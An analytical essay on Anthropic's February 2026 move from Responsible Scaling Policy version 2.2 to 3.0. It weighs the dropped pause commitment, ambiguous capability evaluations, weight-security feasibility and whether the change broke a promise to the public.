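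There is some evidence that Anthropic influences other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's first, and Anthropic reports that some companies have since added classifiers much like its own to guard against biological weapons. These measures are a much smaller sacrifice than a pause, so they don't show that others would follow Anthropic in stopping. The argument for continuing also covers only what the world would lose if Anthropic fell behind. A company at the frontier pushes its rivals to move faster, and a pause would remove some of that pressure. This effect is hard to estimate, but leaving it out makes the case for continuing look stronger than it is.

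Williams and Freund disagree most sharply with Karnofsky over whether a pause could persuade anyone. They think it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and that it could have prompted action on the collective problem. They don't expect a Risk Report to have the same effect if it calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment anyway. Karnofsky thinks that in the current political environment, a pause would make Anthropic look deluded and alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire people. He also argues that a company in the lead can call for a legally enforced slowdown more credibly than one that has fallen behind.

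The case for a pause depends heavily on how likely it is to lead to rules for all developers, as an invented example shows. Suppose Anthropic's next model would add 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe, and letting less careful companies lead would add 2 points. A pause that persuades nobody would then raise the risk by 1 point. If rules for all developers would remove 10 points of risk, the pause would reduce the expected risk as long as it had more than a 10 percent chance of leading to them. Neither Karnofsky nor Williams and Freund give a number for that chance, and a reader who shares all of Karnofsky's other views could still favour a pause if they were somewhat more optimistic that it would lead to such rules.

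Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, and has a private document describing them. But he objects to promising one in advance because he has very little confidence that he could define those circumstances well enough. He also doubts that any leading company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced in November 2026, shows that a short halt is possible, but he thought the old rules might require one lasting years.

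A collective problem seems to call for a rule that applies to everyone, so Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They say its efforts seem to fall short of what its own reasoning implies, though they accept that the politics are difficult. Anthropic had already called government engagement necessary and achievable but "a long-term project", and it wrote in February 2026 that discussion of safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. It has also looked for ways to coordinate with other developers. In 2026 it asked for an antitrust waiver, because competitors that agree to slow down risk breaking competition law. The request fits the collective action argument better than it fits Karnofsky's view that some rivals would not want to slow down at all.

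Dropping the commitment to pause could make regulation less likely. Karnofsky concedes that officials might conclude that companies recommend strict measures they don't intend to follow. They might also conclude that safety cannot be left to companies. He thinks both conclusions are largely true, and would rather send that message than keep a commitment he doesn't believe in.

The collective action argument is persuasive against a long pause that starts automatically while careless rivals continue. But by itself it supports only an exception for when rivals are careless, and version 2.2 already had one. To justify removing the pause rule, Anthropic needed to show that the rule itself was flawed.

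### Thresholds that tests could not settle

Anthropic had planned to strengthen its safeguards when a model crossed a capability threshold, and hoped to use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to do the same. But it found that models could approach a threshold for a long time without clearly crossing it. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as its example. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either.

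Anthropic says it supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do physical experiments, and that the results remained ambiguous. It does not name the trial, but it very probably means the one that *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that month. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that brings together major AI developers.

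The trial took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group, of 76, could use the internet but no AI, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. In 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the construction of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

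The study mainly measured how many participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless test virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | How firm is the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | No significant difference |
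| Succeeded at growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | Just short of significance (P = 0.059) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, those who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | Significant (P = 0.025) |
| Average effect on a typical task, estimated afterwards | 1.42 times the success rate | – | Uncertain; plausible range 0.74 to 2.62 |

Other results also favoured AI slightly. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the models more did not do better. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

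The trial was too small to rule out a large effect on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks proved much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the sequence. It also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

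Computer-based tests published the same month suggested that AI helps novices a great deal, whereas the laboratory trial suggested that it helps them modestly, if at all. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5 percent of questions correctly with the internet alone and over 17 percent with AI. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277.

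The laboratory trial also illustrates Anthropic's complaint about timing. For most of the trial, the newest Anthropic models available were from the Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series. By the time the results appeared, the company had released Claude Opus 4.6, so even a clear finding would have been about older models.

The ambiguity was real, but it is less clear why it counted against the old policy. Version 2.2 already required Anthropic to treat a threshold as crossed when in doubt, as it did when it activated ASL-3. This worked while the safeguards were practical. At the higher thresholds, doubt alone could have forced Anthropic to pause for years, with no convincing evidence of danger to show others. Ambiguity therefore strengthens the argument that Anthropic would persuade nobody by pausing alone, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should have dropped the burden of proof.

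### The judgement on Claude Opus 4.6

The threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, AI R&D-4, caused similar trouble less than three weeks before version 3.0 took effect. In early February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and determined that it had not crossed that threshold. The automated tests were of little help in deciding this. In one test, Opus 4.6, running inside experimental software, made a piece of low-level code 427 times faster. Anthropic had estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. On another set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have shown that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it scored 0.61.

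Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether there was a more than 50 percent chance that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, 11 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and that in the final count none of the 16 thought the model could do the job already or was likely to within three months.

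There were good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a researcher. Staff said that it struggled to manage a week's work with the usual uncertainties, to revise its plans when it learned something new, and to find simple solutions. But they said that, with some help, it sometimes finished a week of entry-level work in less than a day. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent. Anthropic described its position as "a gray zone" and thought it very likely that models could cross the threshold in the near future.

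METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The lowest answer on Anthropic's survey was "unlikely", defined as less than 50 percent, so the result would have looked the same if every respondent had put the chance at 45 percent. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and one of them never directly answered the question. The survey form also asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards a low answer. METR concluded that the risk was very low partly because of its own tests, and partly because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

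METR also questioned whether the survey measured the right thing. If AI carried out all the experiments and engineering while people still chose the direction of research, progress might already speed up enormously. A model could then be dangerous without fully replacing any researcher.

The case supports Anthropic's claim that the thresholds were hard to apply. But some of the ambiguity came from a poor survey. METR suggested asking more people, using neutral wording and letting respondents give any probability, all of which would have been easy to do. Anthropic could have improved its measurements considerably before concluding that the science was not ready.

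### Could Anthropic have built the safeguards?

Anthropic's third argument is that the strongest safeguards might be "outright impossible" without collective action. As an example, it cites a RAND (2024) report on protecting model weights, for which researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and in government. The report sets out five security levels. RAND considered the highest, SL5, "currently not possible" and thought achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

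RAND's statement about SL5 doesn't show that Anthropic could not have met its old requirement. The strictest requirement in version 2.2 was for at least ASL-4 security, which Williams and Freund equate with SL4, one level below SL5. The statement would show this only if "at least" ASL-4 turned out to mean SL5. Karnofsky's argument is more direct. He thinks that a company that kept developing AI quickly could not have achieved reliable protection against states within about two years.

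RAND's judgement was also partly about how companies use their models. SecurityWeek quotes RAND as writing that it was not feasible to protect models "interacting with the internet" against the most capable attackers. A company that sells access to its models online has to connect them to the internet. Keeping its best model on an isolated network would make that model easier to protect, but the company would lose most of the model's customers.

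RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, over five months after the change, was more optimistic. It concluded that developers could already build SL5 facilities with proven technologies. Such a centre would run trained models behind strict internal partitions and use devices that let data flow in only one direction. Its operators would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design does not cover training new models, and it would not suit a service with millions of users. Still, Anthropic can no longer cite SL5 as simply impossible. The obstacle is that SL5 is hard to combine with a fast-moving commercial business.

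Karnofsky also doubts that anyone can promise very low risk from very advanced AI systems that have goals of their own. Some dangers may appear only in systems that do not exist yet, and researchers may end up with no better than an educated guess about them, even with more money.

A pause rule is meant for the case in which safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate measures. If those measures turn out to be impossible, the natural conclusion is that the company should not build the model. Anthropic avoids that conclusion only by arguing that others would build one anyway, with less care. The difficulty of the safeguards therefore explains why the pause would have been long, but it does not justify dropping the pause without this collective action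 argument.

Karnofsky writes that when he first promoted such policies in 2023, he already thought that companies could not protect model weights from states if powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the requirement anyway, hoping that it would build agreement about what was desirable and that people would work something out later. He did not expect others to read the policy as a hard promise that would be very difficult to revise.

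### Did the old rules distort Anthropic's judgement?

Karnofsky's main complaint is that the policy created enormous pressure inside Anthropic to find that models lacked the abilities covered by the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds, or that the safeguards were on track. The pause that would otherwise have followed could have been extremely damaging to the business and, he thinks, of little benefit to the public. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

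This admission comes from someone who led the rewrite and wanted to justify it, but it is more believable because it reflects badly on his employer. The flaws that METR found in the Opus 4.6 survey fit the same pattern, since most made a low-risk answer more likely. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed staff hard to change their answers, though it read only summaries of those conversations. The stakes at AI R&D-4 were also modest, because crossing it would not have forced a pause.

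A change to a biology test at the higher CBRN-4 level shows how hard it is to tell pressure from honest revision. Anthropic had experts write a protocol for reconstructing a virus with the model's help, then counted their critical mistakes out of a possible 18. It had planned to treat an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 for Opus 4.6 because it thought this better reflected what would go wrong in a real laboratory. The experts who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical mistakes, which was too many to trigger the warning under either threshold. But the new threshold makes it harder for a future model to trigger the warning, and outsiders cannot easily judge whether the reasons for the change were purely scientific.

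Karnofsky also thinks the old requirements no longer helped people do their work. A company can organise itself around a target that is ambitious but achievable, as resistance to jailbreaks was. Teams with different managers and priorities had to cooperate to run the classifiers cheaply, deal with complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and get other companies that sold access to Claude to apply the same rules. He believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very much like the RSP.

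The ASL-4 goals had no such effect, because they were daunting and abstract. According to Karnofsky, the company could either attempt long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve its security gradually and hope that the deadline did not arrive soon. The ASL-3 effort was more successful, but he worries that its focus on stopping theft of the model weights took attention from the many small, dull improvements that would have made the whole company more secure. He is also unsure whether the work on jailbreaks deserved all the effort it received.

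These observations are a good argument for the Frontier Safety Roadmap, but a weaker one for letting Anthropic proceed when it misses its goals. If a heavy penalty tempts a company to misjudge its own models, the company can reduce the penalty or let someone else judge them. Version 3.0 mostly reduces the penalty. Anthropic could instead have kept a duty to stop and let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky's reservations about outside reviewers explain why this would have been risky in early 2026, when the company had almost no experience with them, but those reservations are reasons to introduce outside judgement gradually.

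Version 3.0 does not completely remove the temptation to understate risk either. Anthropic has less to lose than before from reporting high risk, but doing so can still embarrass the company, alarm customers and attract regulators.

### Three ways out

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had three options. It could have honoured the pause commitment, but then rivals would have overtaken it and, as Anthropic sees it, its safety research would have suffered. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause when it would otherwise have had to pause, but then it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the danger, even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and introduce other measures to compensate.

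They prefer the third option because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow. They first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They had also never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Someone who had thought a pause likely would lose more from the change and have less reason to call the third option the honest one.

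Version 2.2's escape clause already dealt with the problem that Anthropic says drove the rewrite. Anthropic could have left version 2.2 in force until a careless rival reached a threshold, and only then lowered its safeguards. Karnofsky does not think this would obviously have been wrong, but he leans against it. He expects that using the clause would have alarmed nobody and would have taught other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He preferred a change made in advance and on principle to one made at the last possible moment, which he thought could come relatively soon.

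He also rejects adding the new documents to the old rules, because staff need to know which work comes first and the Roadmap's achievable goals would have competed with the old policy's much more demanding ones. He sees less of a conflict with Risk Reports, but thinks Anthropic would have written them under constant pressure to show that no model had crossed a threshold.

His point about priorities is reasonable, but it does not rule out every compromise. Anthropic could have kept a duty to pause for the most extreme danger, with an exception for when rivals are careless, and still told its security teams to follow the Roadmap in their daily work. The duty would not have to determine what those teams work on first. Appendix A keeps only a small part of such a duty.

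### Competition, funding and the Pentagon

Many news reports explained the change more simply, saying that Anthropic wanted to keep up with its competitors. The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* gives this reason in its headline. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, came close to saying the same when he told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*).

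This explanation fits Anthropic's own argument, whose main premise is competition. The question is whether the company wants to stay at the front for safety or for its business. Either motive would lead to the same policy, so the text of version 3.0 cannot settle this. Karnofsky says openly that he wants the largest reduction in risk for a given amount of commercial harm, partly because he expects very costly rules with small benefits to provoke a backlash against safety work in general. A possible pause of several years very likely also worried the company's leaders for ordinary commercial reasons.

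Anthropic held a funding round in February 2026, the same month it published the new policy. Investors would prefer a company that had not promised to stop selling its best products under conditions it might soon meet. That gave Anthropic a motive to change the policy, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the funding caused the change.

The change came in the same week that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei an ultimatum to roll back the company's safeguards or lose a $200 million contract. Enterprise AI World reported the two events together, under a headline that said the rollback came "amid threats" from the Defense Department, and readers could easily conclude from this that Anthropic had given in.

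The dispute with the Pentagon is unlikely to explain the change. According to a CNN report cited by Enterprise AI World, Anthropic was unwilling to give way on two uses of its models, AI-controlled weapons and the mass surveillance of American citizens. Neither version of the RSP contains rules on these uses. Dropping the pause on training therefore gave the Pentagon nothing it was asking for, and Anthropic was still refusing its actual demands. Anthropic's announcement gives only ambiguous tests, politics and unreachable safeguards as reasons, and doesn't mention the Pentagon or Anthropic's investors.

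Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and says he first pushed for the move to version 3.0 that February, a year before the ultimatum and the funding round. He describes the process as long and laborious, and wishes it had been much faster. If his account is accurate, neither event can have started the rewrite. Either could still have affected when Anthropic finished it or how much the company was willing to give up, but Anthropic has published no earlier drafts to check this against.

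Chris Painter, METR's director of policy, told TIME that Anthropic believed it had to move into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what AI could do. This explanation fits the evidence better than the Pentagon theory. Anthropic could not measure its models' abilities well enough to satisfy METR, and it had no plan to stop a determined state from stealing the models without slowing its own progress. Its leaders also saw a reasonable chance that its models would soon have abilities likely to cross the thresholds for a pause. In that case, Anthropic would have had to slow down or change its policy.

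## Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic did not break the policy as written. It replaced version 2.2 using the procedure set out in the policy, before any model had triggered a pause. But for more than two years it had described the policy as a commitment to stop under certain conditions, and some of its employees had told at least one critic to hold the company to that commitment. People who relied on those assurances have a fair complaint, even though Anthropic announced the change openly.

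### What the text allowed

Anyone who read version 2.2 closely could see that Anthropic might weaken or remove the pause rule. The Board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a careless rival reached a threshold. On its public page, Anthropic also calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and writes that the governance of AI risks should be "iterative".

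On this reading, Anthropic promised no more than to follow the policy in force and change it only through the Board. It kept that promise as far as the pause is concerned. It had ASL-3 security in place, had not concluded that any model needed more, and never used the escape clause.

Anthropic could have let people down by amending the policy even if it had the right to amend it. Suppose a landlord tells a tenant in January that he won't sell her flat this year, and that he will let her know if his plans change. In May he tells her that he is selling. He has done what he said he would do. But if she turned down another flat in February because of his assurance, she is worse off than if he had said nothing, and she can reasonably blame him. How much depends on how firmly he spoke and how much warning he gave.

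Anthropic gave the public no warning of version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Karnofsky had earlier collected private comments on previews.

### How Anthropic and its staff described the policy

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling whenever its safety procedures fell behind, except in an "extreme emergency". It called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy. In October 2024 it said its core commitment was unchanged, and in May 2025 it still called the policy a public commitment.

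Outsiders took Anthropic at its word. In May 2025, Obsolete told its readers that the company had committed not to release a model that tests found too risky until it had sufficient protections. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said of the old policy that if Anthropic believed its tools had outgrown its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". Both summaries omit the policy's exception in case rivals acted recklessly. But version 2.2 put the commitment in its introduction and the exception in a footnote.

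Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, writes in the comments on Karnofsky's post about version 3.0 that Anthropic employees gave him the same assurance in person. He says they told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to a mast. The phrase refers to deliberately giving up the power to change one's mind, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

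In these conversations, Habryka had raised a different grievance, his belief that Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to advance AI capabilities. Many employees disputed this. He writes that in almost every conversation they contrasted any such vague promise with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. They told him that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned more, but none of them said that it applied only if other companies adopted similar policies.

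This is one person's account of private conversations, and Habryka does not name the employees. It is still fairly good evidence, because it matches what Anthropic was publishing at the time and because Karnofsky, who disagrees with Habryka about the change, accepts the central point. Karnofsky writes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to the mast, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. He wishes the original policy had looked less like a set of unilateral commitments. Habryka exempts Karnofsky from the complaint and says Karnofsky's comments on the subject had been clear and consistent.

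Karnofsky's earlier writing mostly supports this. He had presented such policies mainly as a way to build agreement that could lead to regulation, and he says a long voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. In his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he suggested that early commitments could contain escape clauses, but he did so outside his definition of if-then commitments. Another commenter pointed out that this definition includes a delay "if needed" but doesn't mention competitors.

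It is harder to show how many people acted on these assurances. One commenter wrote that Anthropic had broken a meaningful promise that people had based career decisions on. Karnofsky replied that this was probably partly true, but that he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had relied on it.

Amodei has since given some indirect evidence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because they knew the company for some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, so that those companies will copy it. He does not mention the RSP there, but it was one of Anthropic's best-known safety practices for most of the company's history, so some of those recruits very probably had it in mind.

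### The first reports

TIME broke the news on the day version 3.0 took effect. According to Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), a wiki entry on TIME's article, company officials told the magazine that Anthropic was dropping "the central pledge of its flagship safety policy". That description is fair, since Anthropic itself singled out the pause in 2023.

Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly. Kaplan, who was in charge of interpreting the policy as Responsible Scaling Officer, spoke as if the old version had contained such commitments. Karnofsky calls them "implied", but Kaplan's description is closer to how most readers had understood the text.

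Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who defended the new policy by saying they preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Some employees had used the same image to reassure Habryka.

Chris Painter's remark to TIME about triage supports the view that the old plan was failing, but does not settle whether Anthropic was entitled to abandon it without notice.

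### Can a company revise a promise and still keep it?

Habryka argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing under a given condition if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. In his view, Anthropic would pause only if its leaders thought a pause was a good idea, because otherwise they would rewrite the policy. If the leaders saw it that way too, he thinks they should have said at the time that the RSP was an internal document published for transparency, and that outsiders should not treat it as a promise.

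Critics had quoted an earlier defence of the policy by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. He replied that he had only been answering a complaint that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. He had said, correctly, that the text did make this clear, but had not claimed that the text would never change. He added that he had always expected such policies to work by turning into regulation, and that he now thinks this very unlikely.

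Hubinger's distinction is sound, but it doesn't help Anthropic much. A clear rule about when to stop is valuable to outsiders mainly because they expect it to still be in force when it is needed. Anthropic removed its rule when its leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing it within two years.

Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic could revise the policy at any time, because this revision took a year of hard work. He also complains that the old policy's thresholds put enormous pressure on staff to find that models had not crossed them. If so, people inside the company must have taken the consequences seriously, which is evidence against Habryka's view. A promise a company can withdraw is weaker than one a court would enforce, but it can still affect what the company does while it lasts.

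The two sides also disagree about what kind of revision people should have expected. Several commenters had assumed that Anthropic would adjust its protections as it learned more but keep the basic structure, in which a dangerous ability triggers a required response. Karnofsky says that his other major projects changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed to a policy that could change only in its details. It was reasonable for him to expect major changes, since the field was new in 2023, but he could expect them because he had helped develop the idea behind the policy. An outsider who read that Anthropic would loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency had no reason to expect them.

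More broadly, he argues that treating every loosening of a commitment as dishonourable discourages companies from correcting their mistakes. He would like critics to judge each change on its merits, without assuming that a weaker commitment is a worse one. There is a real danger that other companies will learn to promise as little as possible if Anthropic suffers more for withdrawing a promise than its rivals do for never making one.

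But outsiders learn very little from a promise that a company can drop without losing any reputation. Karnofsky also relies on the embarrassment of going back on a commitment to make the Frontier Safety Roadmap work. He can't consistently want people to hold Anthropic to its new goals and not mind that it abandoned the old ones. The reasonable middle position is that Anthropic should lose some reputation for the change, but less because it explained the change and made it before a pause came due.

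Karnofsky is also not neutral, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. One commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned the financial interests involved. These ties don't make his arguments wrong, and some of what he says is awkward for the company, but they are a reason to give less weight to his judgement that a pause would have done the public little good.

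One participant in the discussion wrote that Habryka's view of these policies had aged better than their own, though they still disagreed with Habryka on important points.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

The accusation reached a much wider audience in November 2026. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading publicly, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They write that the company exploits a reputation for safety, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

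The statement does not name the RSP, but the organisers' announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), connects the two. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the announcement accuses Anthropic of weakening the policy in February and dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.

Anthropic made that change openly. It announced version 3.0 itself, its officials spoke to TIME, and Karnofsky published a long defence of the new version. The word "quietly" better fits the 2025 removal of the deadline for defining ASL-4.

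The website names about 90 signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #86* (November 2026), reported over 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed.

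A coalition this broad is unusual, but its size doesn't show how many people object to the end of the pause rule. The safety pledges take up half a sentence in a statement mainly about power and self-improving AI. Signers who want faster progress probably had reasons other than wanting Anthropic to stop.

Amodei had answered much the same charge four weeks earlier. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, had published a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic, including its decision to drop its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine better but defended the change to the RSP as necessary flexibility.

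He also offered his own list of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. One concerned its Mythos-class models. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had these models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz agrees that the nine decisions were expensive, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

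The list is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic never gives anything up for safety, but a weaker answer to Calvin's complaint that Anthropic no longer promises to stop under the RSP. Examples of Anthropic choosing to wait do not replace that promise.

### What are the remaining commitments worth?

The change shows that Anthropic will withdraw a commitment if its leaders come to think that keeping it would require a large sacrifice and do little good. Outsiders should therefore have less trust in the remaining commitments that would require larger sacrifices.

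| Commitment in version 3.0 | Likely cost of keeping it | Can outsiders tell if Anthropic breaks it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Staff time and some embarrassment | Yes, if a report is late; less easily if it is poor |
| Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Computing power, security work and complaints about blocked requests | Partly, by attempting jailbreaks; most security is hidden |
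| Match a competitor's better protection if the cost is similar | Moderate by definition | Rarely, since only a "significant effort" is required |
| Delay a highly capable model in certain competitive situations | Possibly months of lost progress | Hardly, since Anthropic judges whether the conditions hold |

The commitment to produce Risk Reports is the easiest to trust, because Anthropic must produce one at least twice a year and so builds up a record that people can check. The duty to delay most resembles the commitment that Anthropic dropped. Delaying would be expensive, the duty would rarely apply, and the people bound by it can propose changing it.

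Williams and Freund, who preferred an honest change to a commitment that Anthropic would not follow, see the matter more favourably. They think the change may even make the rest of the policy more believable, since a company that has dropped the promises it did not mean to keep presumably means to keep the others. This inference is fair after one revision but would be much weaker after a second, and Karnofsky would like the next revision to be somewhat easier than this one was.

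Anthropic's recommendations to the industry may also have become less persuasive. Opponents of strict rules can now point out that Anthropic recommends them without promising to follow them. A commenter on LessWrong compared the company to someone who preaches veganism while eating meat. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Anthropic argues that the rules work only if they bind everyone, and a person can consistently call for a tax that they would not pay voluntarily. But the rules would persuade more people if Anthropic had already shown that a company could operate under them.

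Amodei made new but limited promises in his November essay. He calls a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is much narrower than the rule in version 2.2, which required Anthropic to stop when it lacked adequate security for a particular model, even if its leaders were confident that they would eventually solve the problem.

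Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wants lawmakers to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, so the company has promised at most about a quarter of what it recommends. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost too inadequate for words. He assumes, optimistically, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach the critical level, in which case the 14-day waits would add 12 weeks in total.

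The waiting period is too short to change the course of AI development, and Anthropic calls it an experiment. But it has some advantages over the old promise. It specifies exactly what Anthropic will not do and for how long, it will apply to every new frontier model, and it is easy enough to keep that Anthropic can be expected to do so. METR's staff inside the company could in principle check whether Anthropic keeps the promise.

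Anthropic's delay in training its next model, announced in the same essay, is stronger evidence of good intentions. No rule explicitly required the delay, and Nolan reports that the company may extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. The shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened, though share prices move for many reasons.

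A voluntary delay shows what Anthropic's present leaders will do when they think waiting is right. The old commitment was supposed to cover the harder case, in which they would rather proceed or other people are in charge. Anthropic's conduct since February offers some reassurance about its leaders, but it cannot show what the company would do in that case.

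## How easily can the policy be changed?

Anthropic can change the policy quickly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose an amendment, the Board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the new text can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times in its first five months. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4, effective 8 July, as current.

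Press coverage has described version 3.0 as a framework that can and will change. Anthropic writes in the policy that it has "always intended for our RSP to be a living document" and will continually update it. Version 1.0 already included a commitment to regular updates, as Williams and Freund point out. Mowshowitz calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of version 3.0, and Anthropic can indeed change a good deal about how it applies the policy without amending the text.

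### The amendment procedure

Versions 2.2 and 3.0 give the same people the same roles in amending the policy. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish a new text before any changes took effect, while version 3.0 also allows it to publish on the effective date. The practical difference is small, because version 2.2 set no minimum notice period, so a few hours would have been enough. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect. Version 2.2's rule still applied to that change, so Anthropic complied only if it published the text before the change took effect that day.

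Neither version gives outsiders time to object to a change before it takes effect. With a 30-day notice period, people who had relied on the pause rule could have commented before Anthropic removed it.

The Board is the main check on changes to the policy. Directors appointed by the Trust have been a majority since April 2026, so they could presumably block an amendment if they all opposed it. But neither version makes it harder to loosen the policy than to tighten it.

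Version 2.2 required Anthropic to tighten the policy in some cases. Whenever it moved a model to stronger safeguards, it had to reconsider its list of capability thresholds and add any that the new safeguards would not cover. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises continual updates, but no similar event requires them.

Some changes need no amendment, because the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what unclear passages mean and Anthropic chooses its own tests for each threshold. Version 1.0 required the Board to approve the tests in advance, but Anthropic dropped this requirement in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often.

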